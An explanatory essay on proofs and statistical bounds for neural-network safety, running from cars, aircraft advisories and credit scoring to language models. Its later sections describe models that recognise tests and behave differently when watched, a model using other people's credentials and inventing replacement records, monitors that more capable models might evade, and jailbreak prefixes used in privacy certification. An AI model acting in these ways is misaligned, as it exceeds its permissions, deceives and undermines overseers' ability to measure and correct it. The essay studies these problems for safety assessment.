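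The meaning of a "very unlikely" input is also unclear. GC-3's domain is so large that almost any real applicant, described in full, is a very unlikely input. The argument from Mangal and colleagues therefore works only if the combined probability of all failing inputs is low. They acknowledge that the input distribution is usually unknown and propose to approximate it from data, but data are scarcest for rare inputs. A lender with 10,000 records can't tell whether a type of applicant makes up one in a million or one in a billion.

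For accidental failures, a rate seems the right measure when preventing every failure would take unreasonable effort or expense. Societies treat road accidents this way. A rate does not justify accepting failures that a quick check could catch before they affect anyone. A lender that can run its network twice for each applicant has little reason to accept a 0.1% rate of inconsistent decisions, even if that rate is an acceptable description of the network.

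### A proof with a probability on its assumptions

A safety argument can also combine both kinds of guarantee. Krook and colleagues do this for a car that has to avoid pedestrians. They begin with a target rate for each range of impact speeds. For example, impacts below 10 km/h must be at least 100,000 hours apart on average. On urban roads at 50 km/h, they assume one encounter with a pedestrian per 1,000 hours, so at most 1% of encounters (1,000/100,000) may end in such an impact.

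They then set the 1% aside and look for a proof of the simpler statement "there are no impacts with pedestrians". The proof relies on a formal model with four parts:

| Part of the model | What it states |
|---|---|
| Planning | If the situation is not safe, the car requests maximum braking |
| Sensing | Within the sensor's range, the car places a pedestrian at most ε further away than the true position, and never places a pedestrian who is ahead behind the car |
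| Acting | The car's real acceleration exceeds the requested acceleration by at most δ |
| Surroundings | Pedestrians cross at no more than a stated speed |

If all four statements are true during an encounter, the proof rules out an impact. An impact therefore requires at least one of them to be false. Setting the surroundings aside for now,

P(impact) ≤ *p*(sensing fails) + *p*(planning fails) + *p*(acting fails).

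If the three probabilities add up to at most 1%, the model holds with probability at least 0.99 and the car meets the target. The developer might allow 0.7% for sensing, 0.1% for planning and 0.2% for acting. Adding the probabilities is valid even if the failures are linked, as when heavy rain affects both the camera and the brakes.

This division makes testing easier. A neural network that detects pedestrians would belong to the sensing part, and the developer can test most of that part on recorded data without driving the car. The recordings are still useful when the planning software changes. The developer also doesn't need to know how sensing errors are distributed, because the proof covers every error up to ε. But the 0.7% applies to a whole encounter, so a network that is accurate in 99.3% of individual images may not be good enough.

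Krook and colleagues illustrate the structure of the argument but assume that the proof exists. They also give no evidence for the statement about the surroundings, and acknowledge that someone must check it for the roads where the car will drive. If 2% of encounters involved a runner faster than the stated speed, the bound on impacts would rise from 1% to 3%.

Severe impacts are a larger problem. The strictest target, for impacts above 40 km/h, is one per billion hours, or one in a million encounters on the same roads. The proof rules out all impacts while the model holds but sets no limit on impact speed when it doesn't. Meeting the target with this proof alone would therefore require the model to hold in all but one in a million encounters. Showing that at 95% confidence would take about 3 million test encounters without a violation. A second proof might help, for instance one showing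 that sensing errors somewhat larger than the model allows can cause only slow impacts. The developer would then need to show the one-in-a-million rate only for gross errors.

### Verified outputs in a model of an encounter

If engineers can model the random behavior of the surroundings, they can include the probabilities in the analysis. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) does this for networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The networks replace a large lookup table and need about a thousandth of the storage. Each network takes four inputs: the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, and the time until they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. It outputs one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "clear of conflict".

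The researchers wanted to bound the probability of a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The method has three steps:

1. Divide the inputs into small cells and use a verifier to find every advisory that the network might give somewhere in each cell.
2. Give every cell that contains a near collision a probability of 1.
3. Work backwards from these cells. For each possible advisory, calculate the probability of a near collision from the random movements of both aircraft, and keep the highest result.

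In symbols, the bound for a cell *c* is

*P*(*c*) = max over advisories *a* of Σ *pᵢ* × *P*(worst cell reachable through outcome *i*),

where *pᵢ* is the probability of outcome *i*. Suppose the verifier finds two possible advisories in a cell, each with three outcomes whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the worst cells reachable after one advisory have bounds of 1%, 2% and 10%, the sum is 3.1%. If those after the other have bounds of 2%, 2% and 20%, the sum is 5.6%. The cell's bound is then 5.6%, even if the network gives the worse advisory in only a tiny corner of the cell.

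Because of these worst-case choices, large cells make the bound useless. In a simplified version with the other aircraft descending at 90 feet per second, Katz and colleagues split cells further wherever the bounds of the reachable cells differed by more than a threshold:

| Threshold for splitting | Cells | Time | Bound on a near collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further splitting | 340,000 | 157 s | 100% |
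| 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 100% |
| 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 37.2% |
| 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 3.05% |

The network is the same in every row, so the fall from 100% to 3.05% comes entirely from a finer analysis. The full problem took about ten days to compute and gives a bound of 6.05% for encounters that begin 40 seconds before the aircraft come close horizontally. If both aircraft begin in level flight, the bound is 4.73%.

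The 6.05% figure is deterministic about the starting conditions and probabilistic only about what the aircraft do next. It holds for every starting position and speed within the stated ranges, so nobody needs to know how often each one occurs. A regulator who wants a rate per flight hour would still have to know how often such encounters happen.

An all-or-nothing analysis would be less informative here because it would classify the system as unsafe if any sequence of accelerations led to a collision, however improbable that sequence was. Some earlier studies proved that the aircraft would not collide, but only under strong assumptions about how they move. Katz and colleagues point out that once these assumptions are relaxed, such a sequence probably exists.

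The bound depends on how well the model of movement matches real flight. Some of the model's assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. For example, after an advisory to climb or descend, the pilot in the model responds a second late and has a 20% chance of accelerating in the wrong direction. Other assumptions may be too favourable. The other aircraft's acceleration takes one of three values at random every second, so five seconds of steady upward acceleration has a probability of only 1 in 243, but a real pilot who has begun to climb may well continue.

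The method also suits few classifiers. In the worst case, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and Katz and colleagues say the method will not scale to images. Krook and colleagues avoid this by treating sensing as a separate part with its own failure probability, but their bound is calculated by assuming the worst outcome whenever that part fails.

### A safety argument for a credit classifier

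The same approach works for a loan decision. Suppose a lender has bought a credit network that takes the applicant's sex as an input, and the lender can't retrain it. The lender wants to claim that changing the recorded sex would change the automatic decision for at most 0.1% of applicants. A verifier has certified regions that contain 90% of past applicants and left the other regions undecided. The figures are invented.

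| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Changing only the recorded sex is the right comparison | A legal review, and a separate comparison of approval rates for men and women | The separate comparison would reveal discrimination through proxies |
| Every automatic decision concerns an application within the proof's limits | Tests of a filter that sends blank or extreme entries to a person | The filter receives the same data as the network |
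| The certified regions contain no violating pair | The verifier's report, and test runs on the lender's own computers | The network in service behaves like the verified model |
| In the undecided regions, the violation rate is at most 0.1% | 2,995 random past applicants from those regions without a violation, at 95% confidence | Future applicants in those regions resemble past ones |
| At most 30% of applicants fall in the undecided regions | A share of 10% in the past, and a monthly count | The lender stops using the network if the count exceeds 30% |
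| At most 0.05% of applicants are of a new kind that the sample doesn't represent | Records of new products and branches, and expert judgement | The experts are cautious enough |
| No other program uses the applicant's sex | A review of the data that each program receives | No program receives it by another route |

The calculation treats every applicant of a new kind as a violation, as Kläs and colleagues do with inputs outside the scope. The total is then at most

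0.30 × 0.1% + 0.05% = 0.08%,

which meets the target. If the lender had decided in advance to allow one violation in the sample, the bound for the undecided regions would be 0.16% and the total would be just under 0.1%. With two violations allowed, the total would be about 0.11%, which is too high.

The 95% confidence accounts only for sampling error. Suppose the assessor also sees a 2% chance that the proof doesn't apply to the network in service. If the assessor treats the 95% as a degree of belief, the remaining 5% and this 2% add up to 7% doubt, not counting doubt about the other assumptions. An error in the proof would be serious because 90% of past applicants fall in the certified regions. The lender should therefore also test past applicants from those regions, where a single violation would show that something was wrong.

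The lender may not need the proof if it has records of 30,000 past applicants. It can run the network twice on each record, and if no decision changes, this supports a bound of 0.01% without the proof. With the proof, it only needs to test the roughly 3,000 records that fall in the undecided regions. If no decision changes there, the bound is 0.1% within those regions, which contain about 10% of applicants, so the overall bound is also 0.01%.

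The proof becomes useful when the mix of applicants changes, because a change within the certified regions doesn't cast doubt on the bound, and the lender can count how many applicants fall outside those regions. Without the proof, the network might treat any type of applicant inconsistently, so any change in the mix casts doubt on the bound.

The argument so far would not satisfy an applicant who is among the 0.08%. The lender can protect her by adding the two-run check. It can then use the 0.08% to estimate how much work the check will cause. With 100,000 applications a year, the lender should expect at most about 80 referrals.

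### What standards and the law require

Existing standards give some support to such arguments but don't specify when a classifier needs a proof. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the avionics software standard DO-178C, allows developers to replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. They must justify the soundness of the method and all its assumptions, and still run some tests on the target computer. The supplement predates all the neural network verifiers described here.

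Krook and colleagues use a proof for a complete loop of sensing, planning and acting. They note that the road vehicle standard ISO 26262 lists formal methods only for software architecture and individual software units. It makes no recommendation about proofs for a complete loop. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, followed in December 2024. It covers safety requirements, data quality, testing and the evidence for an assurance argument, so an argument like the one for stop signs fits its general approach.

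The EU AI Act applies to credit scoring as well as to many products. *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. According to *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Act sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require a formal proof.

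Both kinds of guarantee could help a provider comply with Article 15. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and a measured rate suits this requirement. The summary also mentions measures against adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered to cause an error. A local robustness proof addresses these inputs directly, whereas an average over ordinary inputs is weak evidence about them.

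These duties do not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the dates after a change to the law in July 2026:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, including creditworthiness assessment, recruitment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products under existing EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

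One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognized, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) page, updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared and that the rest were still under development. A lender therefore has no official standard for measuring accuracy or robustness. The new dates are fixed, so they apply even if the standards are late again.

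Discrimination falls under a separate duty to detect, prevent and correct bias. A lender that wants to compare approval rates between ethnic groups has to know its applicants' ethnicity, which EU law treats as sensitive data. Providers of high-risk systems were already permitted to use such data to detect bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this permission to organizations that use those systems, though only in exceptional cases where it is strictly necessary.

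A credit network on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. A private lender could therefore keep using an older, largely unchanged network without meeting the accuracy and robustness duties. Systems for public authorities have separate rules.

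## What either guarantee can offer for language models

Suppose the lender replaces its credit network with a large language model that reads an applicant's letter and writes a reply. A language model is a neural network that takes a text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network on the longer text, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

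If a language model can reply only "approve" or "refuse", it is a classifier, and individual fairness has its usual meaning, so changing "Mr" to "Ms" in a letter shouldn't change the answer. If the model replies in free text, someone first has to sort the replies into classes such as "harmful" and "harmless".

### Why exhaustive proof does not carry over

FairQuant resolved a network with 10,000 neurons, but probably only because the network had just 625 pairs of possible inputs. Large language models have billions of weights, and a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens.

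The layers are also harder to analyse. Most language models are transformers, which aren't piecewise linear because every layer multiplies intermediate results by one another and applies a softmax. A verifier can bound the results of these steps, but the bounds tend to get looser with every layer.

A faster verifier would still need a formula for the property, and there is no agreed formula for "harmful answer". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts outside the conversation, such as what other medicines the user takes. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read beliefs off a network's weights. People also disagree about whether some outcomes count as harm.

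A measurable stand-in, such as a list of forbidden phrases, avoids these problems, but it may match people's judgement of harm in ordinary use and stop matching once a training procedure optimizes for it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in a 2024 outline of possible safety cases that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is "probably infeasible". Ideally, it would want a safety case to establish a bound on the probability of catastrophe, which is a probabilistic guarantee.

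### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues accept most of these difficulties but argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in powerful systems. They propose "guaranteed safe AI", a family of approaches with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
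- A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

Individual fairness needs no world model because it only relates inputs to outputs. Harm is an outcome, so a proof about harm needs a model of what happens after the output. In the collision-avoidance analysis by Katz and colleagues, for example, that model describes the random movement of the two aircraft.

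The proposal covers both deterministic and probabilistic guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of what they deliver. These are some of the levels:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 2 | Results on a standard set of tests |
| 4 | An automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
| 6 | A method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
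| 8 | Eventual coverage of every input, with a formula for how much remains at any time |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Only levels 8 to 10 on the scale count as strong. FairQuant's bound on the violation rate would belong at level 9. The binomial bound doesn't fit the scale neatly, since an unlucky sample can make it false.

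World models and specifications also have their own scales. A world model can range from an opaque learned simulator to a description formally derived from the laws of physics. A specification can be a plain English instruction that another AI system interprets, a formula for one narrow property, or, at the top of the scale, a complete account of everything people might want.

For language models, the most practical part of the proposal may be that the verifier can check an output instead of the network. One example is a model that translates programs from C into Rust. The verifier has to show that the two programs do the same thing for every permitted input. This is again a comparison of two runs, but of ordinary programs instead of two copies of a huge network. A lender could similarly ask a language model to write a short scoring program, then prove that the program satisfies individual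 fairness and use it to make the decisions. The proof would not depend on the size of the language model.

### Objections to the proposal

One objection is that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably satisfies the specification over *n* steps satisfies it in reality with probability at least

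(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.1%, the guarantee is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. A guarantee of 99% over 1,000 steps requires ε to be about 1 in 100,000. Since ε has to be estimated from observations, the problem of measuring very small failure rates returns.

Proponents of safety proofs also argue that an AI system can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, accurate world models must be possible. This argument seems weaker, because a planner needs only one plan that works, whereas a proof has to cover every way harm could occur. The planner's knowledge may also be spread over weights that no one can audit.

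Their third reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that a proof based on them is worth producing.

Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring the specification to hold for each one. The proof then doesn't depend on estimates of which behaviours are likely, but it may fail if the set is too broad.

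Another objection is that even simple properties of ordinary software take specialists a long time to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to take over much of this work, and proofs suit such systems well because a small program can check the result. One sign of progress is a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, written with Claude in the proof language Lean. The blogger thezvi mentions it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* in November 2026, but he had not yet examined it. Even if the proof is correct, progress of this kind helps the verifier much more than the other two components, because a mathematician starts with an exact statement to prove, and "this advice is harmless" is not an exact statement.

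Dalrymple and colleagues also list applications that need no general definition of harm, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't produce certain pathogens. A guarantee like this applies to the machine, so it holds whatever instructions a language model sends it.

### Changing the demographic term in a prompt

Random sampling carries over to language models more easily, because the binomial bound does not depend on the size of the network. The closest counterpart of an individual fairness check has four steps:

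1. Draw a prompt at random from a stated distribution.
2. Make two or more versions that differ only in a demographic term.
3. Run the model on each version and have a judge decide whether the replies show bias.
4. Repeat with independent draws and calculate an upper bound on the rate of biased sets.

With 50 draws and no biased set, the bound is 5.8% at 95% confidence, exactly as for a small credit network.

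*Lumos* (2025) presents a system for certifying language models, including specifications for counterfactual bias and privacy. The privacy specification shows how much such a certificate depends on the prompt distribution. A program generates a random "jailbreak" prefix, meant to bypass the model's safeguards, and adds it to a request to complete an email address from a public collection of company emails. A separate judge program returns lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model keeps the address private. The certificate therefore applies only to the distribution of prompts this program generates, and does not cover a different kind of jailbreak that a user might invent.

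The same applies to bias. If the lender's recipe fills in names and job titles in ten template letters, a clean result is weak evidence about real letters, which vary in many other ways. Drawing past letters at random would be better, provided someone changes every word that reveals the applicant's sex.

The judge adds another source of error, as wrong labels did for stop signs. If the judge may wrongly clear up to 2% of all sets, a bound of 1% on the sets it flags becomes a bound of 3% on the sets that are really biased. The judge is often a language model too. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) adds random noise to a judge's scores to limit the effect of irrelevant changes in context. Its certificate covers a fixed batch of judgements and a chosen way of altering them, and the paper stresses that it doesn't guarantee anything about unseen contexts.

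It can also be hard to tell why two replies differ. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that tests with paired prompts tacitly attribute every difference to the demographic term, although language models also react to changes that preserve the meaning, and it uses paraphrases as a baseline. Suppose the lender's model changes its decision in 8% of pairs when "Mr" becomes "Ms", and in 7% of pairs when a sentence is reworded. Every one of the 8% of pairs violates individual fairness, but most of these changes may have little to do with sex. Two identical prompts can also receive different replies because of randomness, so some researchers use the same random draws for both prompts.

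Another approach changes how the model chooses its tokens. *COFT* (2026) runs the network on the original prompt and on a counterfactual version, then blends the two scores for each token:

ẑ = (1 − λ)*z*_F + λ*z*_CF.

Here *z*_F is the score with the original prompt, *z*_CF is the score with the counterfactual one, and λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose "approve" scores 3 for a man and 1 for a woman. With λ = 0.25, the blended score is 2.5 for him and 1.5 for her. With λ = 0.5, it is 2 for both. If the blended scores are equal for every token, and swapping the attribute twice restores the original prompt, the two applicants have exactly the same chance of each reply. This would be a deterministic guarantee about probabilities that needs no sample. But it covers only the words that the program swaps, so a letter that mentions a women's college could still reveal the applicant's sex.

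*COFT* itself instead guarantees the coverage of tokens, not the fairness of the finished reply. After blending, it keeps only tokens that are plausible under both prompts, and it sets the cut-off from calibration data so that the true next token is kept at a stated rate. The guarantee assumes that calibration contexts and new contexts are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

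Robustness certificates for language models have similar limits. In *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026), a certificate guarantees performance on altered versions of an example "up to a failure ratio". The guarantee extends to new examples only under further assumptions, including that they come from the same distribution.

### Behaviour too rare to sample

A model that answers a billion prompts will produce about 1,000 harmful replies if it fails once in a million. Ruling out that failure rate takes 3 million randomly sampled prompts with no harmful replies, and a person or a program has to judge every reply.

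Importance sampling reduces the number of draws by sampling more often where failures are likely and correcting for this afterwards. If *p*(*x*) is the real probability of prompt *x* and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test, each failure counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) failures. Suppose one prompt in a million contains a certain rare word, and a tester draws 10,000 prompts that all contain it. If 10 of them cause a failure, the estimated rate from this source is

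10/10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = one in a billion.

The binomial bound for prompts containing the word is about 1.7 in a billion at 95% confidence, which is a guarantee for those prompts if the word's frequency is known. But the sample provides no information about the other 999,999 prompts in a million. If a different word also triggers the failure, the estimate for the whole model is too low, and the error can't be detected from the sample.

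*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compared four methods of estimating these probabilities on very small models, one with two layers. Two of the methods use importance sampling, and two extrapolate from the network's internal values. The results cover eight kinds of text, including English, Spanish and computer code, for each of two models. One importance sampling method had the lowest error in ten of the 16 cases, and the other had the lowest in the remaining six. On one kind of text, their error scores were 1.5 and 4.3. Someone with a new kind of text wouldn't know which of the two to trust, so the result is an estimate, not a bound.

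A language model's replies are random, so each query has its own probability of producing an unwanted behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. If the behaviour is one particular reply, a developer can calculate the probability by multiplying the probabilities of the reply's tokens, even if the model has never produced that reply. For example, a reply of three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.01 has a probability of 1 in 100,000.

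Jones and colleagues found that the largest elicitation probability in a sample grows predictably with the number of queries, and the forecast extrapolates that trend. In an invented example, the largest probability is 1 in 10 million among 100 queries, 1 in a million among 1,000, and 1 in 100,000 among 10,000. Running each of the 10,000 queries once would almost certainly not produce the behaviour, but if the trend continues, the worst of 10 million queries has a 1% chance of producing it.

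According to Jones and colleagues, such forecasts worked across up to three orders of magnitude for behaviours that included help with dangerous chemical synthesis. This makes them more informative than the zero-failure formula, which after 10,000 clean queries still allows about 3,000 failures in 10 million. But the formula holds for any model if the draws are random, whereas the forecast requires the trend to continue. A type of query too rare to appear in the sample or a user who deliberately searches for bad queries could break that trend. Developers can use the forecast to decide where to look, but it can't serve as a bound in a safety case.

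### When a model recognizes a test

All the statistical methods so far assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. A credit network meets this assumption automatically, because the same numbers always produce the same output. But a test prompt may contain clues that real prompts lack, and a language model may respond to them. OpenAI and other developers call this evaluation awareness.

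Suppose a model recognizes a share *r* of its tests and never misbehaves in those. In the other tests and in real use, it misbehaves at a rate *m*. The tests then show a rate of (1 − *r*)*m*, so 2,995 clean tests support only

*m* ≤ 0.1% / (1 − *r*).

| Share of tests recognized | Bound on misbehaviour in use |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |
| 100% | None |

More tests of the same kind can't fix this if the model recognizes all of them. The developer would also need to know *r*, which is difficult because a model can respond to a clue without mentioning it. The problem may be growing, since OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra.

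Tests can also understate how safely a model behaves in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often engage in "metagaming", which seems to mean reasoning about what a test is for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so the tests were informative about which model was safer, but a safety case that relies on a rate also needs an accurate estimate of that rate.

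One way OpenAI describes to reduce the problem is to take real conversations, remove identifying details, and let a new model continue them. This brings the test closer to the operational profile, but if the task involves software tools, another model must simulate their responses, and inconsistencies may reveal the simulation. Real traffic avoids artificial clues, but serious failures may be too rare to appear in it, monitors can miss them, and the mix of tasks changes over time.

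OpenAI also has AI agents search for situations in which a model misbehaves. The agents have found cases of a model using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records. These counterexamples refute a claim of perfect behaviour but do not measure how often the model misbehaves. OpenAI has likewise warned readers not to treat its published incidents as evidence of how often misalignment occurs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026).

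### What a safety case for training can claim

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines do not cover the use of a finished model, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes.

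Some of the guidelines are absolute rules, some concern rates, and some are neither. In the table below, the veto and the automatic pause come from *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, and the others come from The Indian Express. The last column shows what evidence each guideline would need.

| Guideline | Kind of claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every senior reviewer can veto a training run | Absolute | A check of the procedure and of who can start a run |
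| A run pauses if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time | Absolute | A proof or thorough tests of the program that pauses it |
| Automated graders can't see the model's written reasoning | Absolute | A check of the data that each grader receives |
| Live monitoring has high recall | Rate | The share of known misaligned actions that it detects |
| Recognition of tests stays below a blocking threshold | Rate | A measured share, with a way to detect silent recognition |
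| Teams attack the sandbox, the closed environment for training | Neither | A record of the gaps they found and closed |
| People and AI agents review the training data | Neither | A record of what they removed |

One can check the absolute rules because they concern people and ordinary software, not what the model will do. For example, a program that pauses a run after a time limit may be simple enough to prove correct, like the short program that checks a credit network twice.

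A claim of high recall becomes a probabilistic guarantee once it includes a minimum recall, a distribution of actions and a confidence level. If a monitor detects all 299 misaligned actions in a random sample from a specified collection, its recall on that collection is at least 99% with 95% confidence. But the collection can include only actions the developer knows about. If the developer planted them or found them with an earlier monitor, the recall figure may not apply to actions that a more capable model would take to avoid detection.

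Test attacks on the sandbox and reviews of the data can make a system safer without supporting a numerical estimate of its safety. They resemble the objectives in aviation software standards, but an assessor would have little experience to draw on when converting them into a probability.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the guidelines a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems. He also worries about the practice of enumerating risks. Krook and colleagues could add up separate failure probabilities because they assumed a proof that nothing else could cause an impact. Without a proof of that kind for a language model, a developer can put a bound on every risk in its list and still have no bound on the risks that nobody listed.
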